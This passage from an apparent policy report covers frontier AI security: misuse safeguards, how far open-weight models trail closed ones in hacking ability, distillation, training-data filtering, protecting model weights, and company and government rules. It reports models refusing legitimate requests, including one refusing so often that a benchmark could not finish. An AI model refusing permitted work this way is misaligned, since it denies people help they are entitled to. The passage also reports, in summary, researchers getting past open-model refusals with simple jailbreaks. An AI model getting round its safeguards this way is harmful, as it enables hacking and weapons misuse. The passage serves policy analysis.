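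Vetted access can expand within a year too. The most useful addition would be emergency access for organizations under attack, with identity checks done in advance. Companies should also publish how often they refuse legitimate requests, because a company that reports only its resistance to misuse can improve its score by refusing more requests of every kind. Scale AI, which has built a test that measures both wrongful refusals and resistance to misuse, observes that safety tests rarely balance the two.

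Research is needed on how to tell when a long series of harmless-looking requests adds up to a dangerous project. Nobody has a reliable method, particularly when a customer spreads the requests over several accounts or several companies' models. AI companies could share more information about banned users now, but matching fragments of a project across companies would mean pooling private conversations, and most customers would have good reason to object.

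No one has shown that a classifier can withstand a skilled attacker with plenty of time and automated tools. FAR.AI acknowledged in its account of the GPT-5 test that many of the problems it finds have no technical solution yet. Until solutions exist, companies will have to keep finding and fixing jailbreaks one by one, and the strongest hacking and biology models will be safer if access is restricted to a limited group of customers whom the company can identify.

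## Open-weight models and copying through outputs

Restricting a dangerous model to vetted customers achieves little once anyone can download an equally capable one. How long the restriction remains useful depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones and how easily a rival can copy a closed model by training on its answers.

### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into one index of general ability. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open model available and looked for the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better. By this measure, open models lagged by an average of four months. The lag was six months when Epoch required the open model to score higher than the closed one.

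AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures only hacking ability. It puts two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, about 4 to 7 months behind closed models, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Z.ai released a stronger model, GLM-5.3, in August 2026, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* compares it with closed models on an index of hacking ability.

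| Who measured | What the tests cover | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | Best available each day | 4 months on average |
| AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI | A 32-step attack on a simulated company network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

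A lag of a few months makes a substantial difference in ability. Before Mythos Preview, the length of hacking tasks that models could handle doubled every five months. At that rate, a closed model 4 to 7 months ahead can handle tasks 1.7 to 2.6 times as long.

The true lag may be longer. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But people often run private tests of open models through outside providers, and a provider that runs a model badly would make the gap look too large.

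Averages are also a poor guide to sudden jumps. AISI warned that its results couldn't predict whether open models would match the leap that Mythos Preview made in April. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 matched it about five months later, at least in building exploits. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. That difference is small enough to be chance. On another of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%, while two other popular open models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored zero.

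Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in making open ones look dangerous. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.3 and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

### What GLM-5.2 refused

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, gave GLM-5.2 offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks that could serve good or harmful purposes. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it.

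SaferAI also judged GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in both fields. The comparison with Opus on hacking is less certain because the benchmark was incomplete. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and found it "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models, though probably the best open model at the time.

Better refusal training would have helped only against users who don't modify the model. Refusal training changes how a model responds to requests but leaves most of the underlying knowledge in the weights, and restoring an ability takes far less work than building it. Z.ai can protect the version it hosts, but not a copy on someone else's computer.

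Such safeguards may achieve little. Fasano and colleagues got past the refusals of GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude's safeguards. The French company Mistral has released a classifier that anyone can add to an open model. A hospital could use it to keep its chatbot from giving dangerous answers, but an attacker would leave it out.

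### Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

A more durable protection is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights from the start. Before training, software removes hazardous material, such as technical papers on making pathogens more dangerous, from the training text. The finished model then has little hazardous knowledge for anyone to recover.

The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 experiment by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered out text about biological threats and trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. The models did poorly on questions about those threats but kept their other abilities. They still did poorly after further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. This is good evidence for small models, but GLM-5.3 is more than 40 times as large, and a larger model might work out more of the missing knowledge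 from ordinary biology.

A filtered model can also use information that was removed from its training data if it is given a document containing it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that O'Brien's models answered questions about biological threats well when they received a textbook or paper containing the answer. An attacker would still have to find the right document, and a model that knows nothing about the subject may be worse at searching for it, as human beginners are. Nobody appears to have tested this on large models.

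Filtering training data is a poor way to stop a model from helping with hacking. A developer can remove papers on a few dangerous viruses and still have a model that helps most biologists. But finding a flaw in a program takes much the same knowledge as writing the program well, so removing that knowledge would ruin the model for ordinary programmers.

Models can also learn to hack without reading about it. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 by letting it practice hacking tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A computer can check immediately whether an exploit works, so the model can learn from thousands of its own attempts. Models can't get such immediate feedback on biology tasks when only a laboratory can check the result.

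### How a distilled copy differs from a stolen one

Distillation can shorten the lag because a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers instead of discovering everything itself. If those answers include the stronger model's reasoning, the developer's model can learn how to work through a problem as well as the final answer.

In 2026, the American government accused Chinese companies in general of "industrial-scale" distillation. In June, researchers at the security company Graphistry said that GLM-5.2 in particular might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They didn't prove it, and Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). GLM-5.2 came out less than eight weeks after GPT-5.5. That could be enough time to improve a nearly finished model with GPT-5.5's answers,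 but probably not to build one around them.

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the original model with all its abilities, including those its developer blocks for customers. A rival that distills the model gets a copy with only the abilities it learned from its own training and the answers collected from the original. The rival also has to pay for that training and may have to collect answers again when the original improves.

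Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, may illustrate the difference. AISI and CAISI tested it together and found that it beat GLM-5.2 at offensive hacking but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin and couldn't complete the hardest stages of building an exploit. The headline of The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the result. That would make sense if American safeguards had kept the most dangerous answers out of the material Moonshot collected, but the test results alone can't show how Moonshot trained the model.

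To make distillation harder, a company can limit how many questions each account may ask, look for accounts that send similar batches, and show customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of every step. But a rival that wants 10 million answers and controls 20,000 accounts needs only 500 from each, which looks like ordinary use. Summaries also make it harder for honest customers to check the model's work.

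These measures can delay copying, and blocking dangerous answers can leave gaps in the copy's capabilities. But GLM-5.3's practice tasks show that a capable developer can fill such a gap on its own, at least in hacking.

### The case for open weights

More than 70 companies publicly defended open weights in July 2026. Open weights have some benefits that are hard to get any other way. AISI points out that an organization can run an open model without sending its data to anyone, adapt it to a particular job, and rely on it for years because the developer can't change or withdraw it. Researchers can also examine the weights, which some safety research requires.

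Open models can be far cheaper too. AISI estimated that one long attempt on its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but a small security team could afford many more attempts.

Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 during the July attack is the best example of open weights helping defenders. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can help fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. He says developers "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". That objection doesn't apply to most open models, which have no dangerous ability that people can't already get elsewhere.

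Some developers try to show that a new release adds little danger. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the Beam model with 12 open models on tests of biological knowledge and concludes that Beam has a "Limited" effect on the risks from biological weapons, chemical weapons, hacking and loss of control. Such comparisons are useful because withholding a model protects nobody if a better one is already available. But each release raises the baseline for the next comparison, so many small increases in danger could add up to a large one.

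Z.ai tried a compromise with GLM-5.3. It first gave selected security partners access, then published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks is about the average time a single fix took in Project Glasswing. A delay of several months would have given defenders more time, but Z.ai would have had to wait while its competitors released their models.

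### Whether securing weights is still worth the cost

If open models catch up within months, an AI company might seem to be spending heavily to protect capabilities that will soon be free. Strict security also slows the company's research, which could let open developers catch up faster. A state whose own companies are only half a year behind has less to gain from stealing a model than a state with no AI industry.

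But a few months can be enough to fix the most important flaws. Browser makers and cloud companies can repair software and deliver updates well within the lag, though hospitals and factories often can't. Everyone would lose that time if a thief stole the model and sold or published it.

Delays in delivering fixes can waste some of this head start, though. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks after Mozilla had published the code but before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Software makers therefore have to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

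Stealing a model's weights can also give an attacker a longer head start than the published lags, because AISI measures lags between release dates. If a company finishes a model in January and releases it to customers in March, and an open model matches it in August, the measured lag is five months. Someone who stole the weights in January would have a seven-month head start. The head start could be even longer for a model that its developer never releases.

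An open equivalent may not arrive on time, and unlike a theft, it requires a developer to decide to publish the weights. Only one of the three open models in Anthropic's test came close to Mythos Preview, and its developer could have kept the weights private. Open developers may become more cautious as their models become more dangerous, or governments may stop them from publishing.

Most of the spending also protects more than one model. Two-person approval and egress limits, once in place, protect each new model during the months when no public model can match it. A company can move older models to less restrictive servers as open-weight models catch up, provided it checks each dangerous ability separately. GLM-5.3 may have caught up with Mythos Preview in building exploits, but it could still be behind in biology.

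The measures that a company can finish within a year are therefore worth their cost even with a lag of four months. SL5 is harder to justify for a model that an open-weight model will match before the next summer. It makes more sense for a model that can automate AI research, because a thief with enough chips could use the four months to build a stronger model. If the lag shrank to a few weeks, the case for expensive weight security would depend almost entirely on such models and on those that companies never release.

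## What obliges companies to do the work

A security measure can be worth its cost to the public but lose money for the company that pays for it. Suppose a security program costs $300 million and cuts the chance of a theft from 10% to 5%. A theft would cost the company $2 billion in lost business and everyone else $20 billion in damage. The program would save the company an expected $100 million, so a company that considers only its own finances won't pay for it, even though the expected savings for the company and the public together are $1.1 billion.

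These figures are invented, and the company's own loss could be much smaller. For example, a spy agency that runs a stolen model in secret doesn't take away any of the company's customers.

Security also takes time. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* reports Brianna Rosen's view that stopping a state's hackers would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and limiting employee access, which could slow the companies' work on their models. On November 30, 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training a new model by at least six weeks to improve its guardrails. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, he called this "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up about half of a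 three-month lead. Anthropic's shares rose more than 10% that day, but they were recovering from a slide the week before, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors view caution.

### What the companies promise

Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safety and security measures kept the risk acceptable. If a model crossed a capability threshold, Anthropic had to adopt stricter protections against misuse and theft, or else stop.

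The February rewrite dropped that pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer pauses while others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace and the one that paused can no longer do useful safety research. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gives a second justification. Under the old policy, reaching a threshold could trigger very costly protections or even a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached one.

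Both problems are real, but any company that thinks its rivals are less careful could use the first argument to excuse a retreat. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it describes had not yet arisen.

The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The last column shows Google's recommended levels for comparison.

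| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Anthropic's recommendation for the industry | Google's recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic training use known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Level 2+ |
| Stand in for one of the few experts who could develop new ones | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Roughly SL4 | No separate threshold |
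| Automate or greatly speed up AI research | Research on extreme security, and AI monitoring of all critical development work | Roughly SL4, plus protection from insiders with the highest access | Level 3, rising to 4 |

Anthropic therefore believes that a model able to replace a rare weapons expert needs roughly SL4 security, but it promises only protections that it admits won't stop the most capable states. It will follow some of the stricter recommendations if it is confident that its competitors are doing the same. None of these three thresholds concerns hacking, the ability that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview.

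The industry recommendation also depends on politics. Anthropic writes that developers bound by a credible safety regime wouldn't have to treat one another as threats to their weights. So a good international agreement could reduce the security a model needs, although governments often spy on countries they have agreements with.

OpenAI makes a stronger promise about timing, since it requires safeguards for a "Critical" model to be in place during development. But it is vague about what those safeguards would be, as *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out, so outsiders can't tell which attackers they should stop. Google is more specific about security levels, but only recommends them.

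Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria in 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its own. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" let companies decide for themselves whether to take steps as serious as a pause, and it was often unclear who would make the decision. Several companies also measured their risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry without any company breaking its commitments.

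The criteria come partly from aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their safety rules, so the low scores partly reflect a demanding comparison. The scores are also based on what companies have written in their frameworks, and a company may do more or less than that.

### Europe, California and New York

The EU imposes the strictest legal duty. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a class that includes the most capable ones, to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

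The Act doesn't define "adequate" by a RAND level. Developers can show compliance by signing a code of practice. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The code also asks each company to name the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders such as criminals, which is close to the aim of SL3. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes sophisticated insiders, so the AI Office will have to decide how much of the insider threat a company may leave out. The code's security commitment exempts models weaker than one whose weights are already public, which makes sense because stealing such a model would gain a thief little.

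California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that includes their practices for protecting unreleased weights. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a company can comply with a framework that commits it to little. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. By comparison, the maximum fine in Europe would be $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue.

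A law that penalizes companies for breaking their commitments, without specifying what they must commit to, gives them a reason to word those commitments loosely. Anthropic describes its roadmap goals as "not hard commitments", but it had several reasons for that policy, and nothing suggests that SB 53 was one of them.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. But a theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. A company that discovered a foreign agency had copied its best model therefore wouldn't have to tell California under this rule if no such harm had resulted.

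New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes the California and New York laws together as requiring safety frameworks and system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and risks. Outsiders can use these documents to compare companies, but can't tell from them whether someone has left a copy of the weights on an unprotected server.

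### The executive order and the White House accord

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which deals with what frontier models can do. At a House hearing two days later, subcommittee chair Andy Ogles said the order directs the secretaries of the Treasury, Homeland Security and War to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability and to design a voluntary arrangement for giving the government early access to new models (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). In *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, the think tank CSIS supports the order's 30-day review before models are released and wants it to cover biological and nuclear weapons as well as dangerous behavior by the models themselves.

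Such a review can warn the government about a dangerous model, but it doesn't protect the weights, which are already on the company's servers when the 30 days begin. Companies can also decline to take part. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) reports that Warner and four other Democratic senators criticized the administration's standards for judging a model's risk as opaque. Companies can't prepare for a review if they don't know what standards it will apply.

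The White House accord of September 29 deals more directly with security inside the companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and the Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. An auditor could examine how a company protects its weights, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, describes the accord as a promise to "self-police" and reports that no new laws had followed by early December.

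### Khanna's letters

The day after the signing, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to illegally access their weights, and for information on how they defend against such attempts. Alper reports in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* (Reuters, in French) that Khanna fears China could erase America's lead by stealing one advanced model, and that a hostile non-state group could use one to endanger humanity. Khanna also argues that no country's security has ever depended so heavily on the cybersecurity of a handful of companies.

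The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment, and they appear to have given no substantive public answer to the letters. Information about failed theft attempts would be especially useful because the public record of successful thefts is so limited. A company could confidentially tell Congress the number of failed attempts without exposing its defenses.

Khanna is the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, so he can ask questions but cannot compel answers. Democrats won what The Business Times calls sweeping victories in the midterm elections. If the House that convenes in January keeps the committee and Democrats lead it, its chair could seek the same information by subpoena.

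### Proposals for binding rules

Anthropic agrees with Anne Neuberger that AI companies should be required to do more. The framework it proposed in June 2026 covers the security of weights and training infrastructure. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists the framework's other main terms. Companies would publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. A rating and assignment system would match evaluators to companies to stop companies from choosing the most lenient one. The government could block risky models and penalize false statements.

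In November Amodei went further and asked Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. He argued that only a law could ensure that every company complied. Such a law would address the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its own pledge, since a company loses less by being careful when its rivals have to be careful too.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, describe two federal bills outlined on November 19, a revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act. The FRONTIER Act would set a federal minimum for AI rules. A day earlier, a report commissioned by California's governor proposed independent monitors inside AI companies and powers to order emergency shutdowns. None of these proposals is law. Hashim and colleagues consider federal legislation within a few months unlikely but possible, and think states are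 more likely to act quickly. California's governor-elect has promised to start working on the report's recommendations in January.

Congress may act sooner on chips. Lawmakers are negotiating whether to add chip export restrictions to a defense bill that has to pass before the end of 2026. The restrictions could leave a Chinese thief with fewer chips for running a stolen model, but they wouldn't make the weights harder to steal.

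### The case against binding standards

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to keep out smaller competitors. He argues that a large company can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but a maker of small custom models can't. Stokel-Walker (2026) raises a similar concern in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, pointing out that the big American companies are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models threaten their business.

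AI companies that ask for regulation have a conflict of interest, which is a good reason not to let them write the rules. It is a weaker objection to a rule about securing weights, because that rule would burden those companies most and would cost little to a developer that publishes its weights anyway. Lawmakers can also exempt small firms. For example, SB 53's main duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. But a revenue threshold could miss a well-funded startup that trains a dangerous model before earning anything.

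Another objection is that rules would slow American developers and help China. CSIS attributes this view to the Trump administration, calls it unsubstantiated, and says that even some large technology companies disagree. The delay still has to be weighed against the risk of theft. Suppose an American company is six months ahead, strict security would delay it by six weeks, and a theft would wipe out its lead. Perfect security would guarantee a lead of four and a half months, which is better on average than an unprotected six-month lead if the chance of theft is above 25%. Imperfect security would need a higher chance of theft to justify the delay by this measure, but the calculation also leaves out the harm a thief could do with the model.

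Disclosure rules could also help attackers by revealing how a company defends itself. California already lets companies redact their published documents to protect cybersecurity and trade secrets. A regulator could go further and publish only the rating from a confidential assessment. The assessor's notes would be valuable to a spy, so they should stay on the company's premises where possible.

The objection that rules could freeze immature practices is harder to answer. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in detail which tests should determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, or which protections would be enough if it had. A list of measures written into law in 2024 would already be out of date.

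Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring a result instead of a list. For instance, a company might have to show every year that an independent team with a set budget can't copy a dummy file the size of its weights. The regulator could raise the budget or give the team better tools as attackers improve. Such a rule is realistic for SL3, where RAND's experts mostly agreed and the technology exists. The experts disagreed too much about SL4 and SL5 to support a detailed standard, but a law could still require companies to start on work with long lead times, such as choosing sites and ordering secure chips.

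Even a law passed quickly would take time to change anything. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, about a year before it takes effect. With a similar delay, a new security requirement passed in spring 2027 would take effect in 2028. Until then, the EU's duty of adequate cybersecurity is the strongest legal pressure on the companies to protect their weights, and its effect depends on how strictly the AI Office interprets "adequate".
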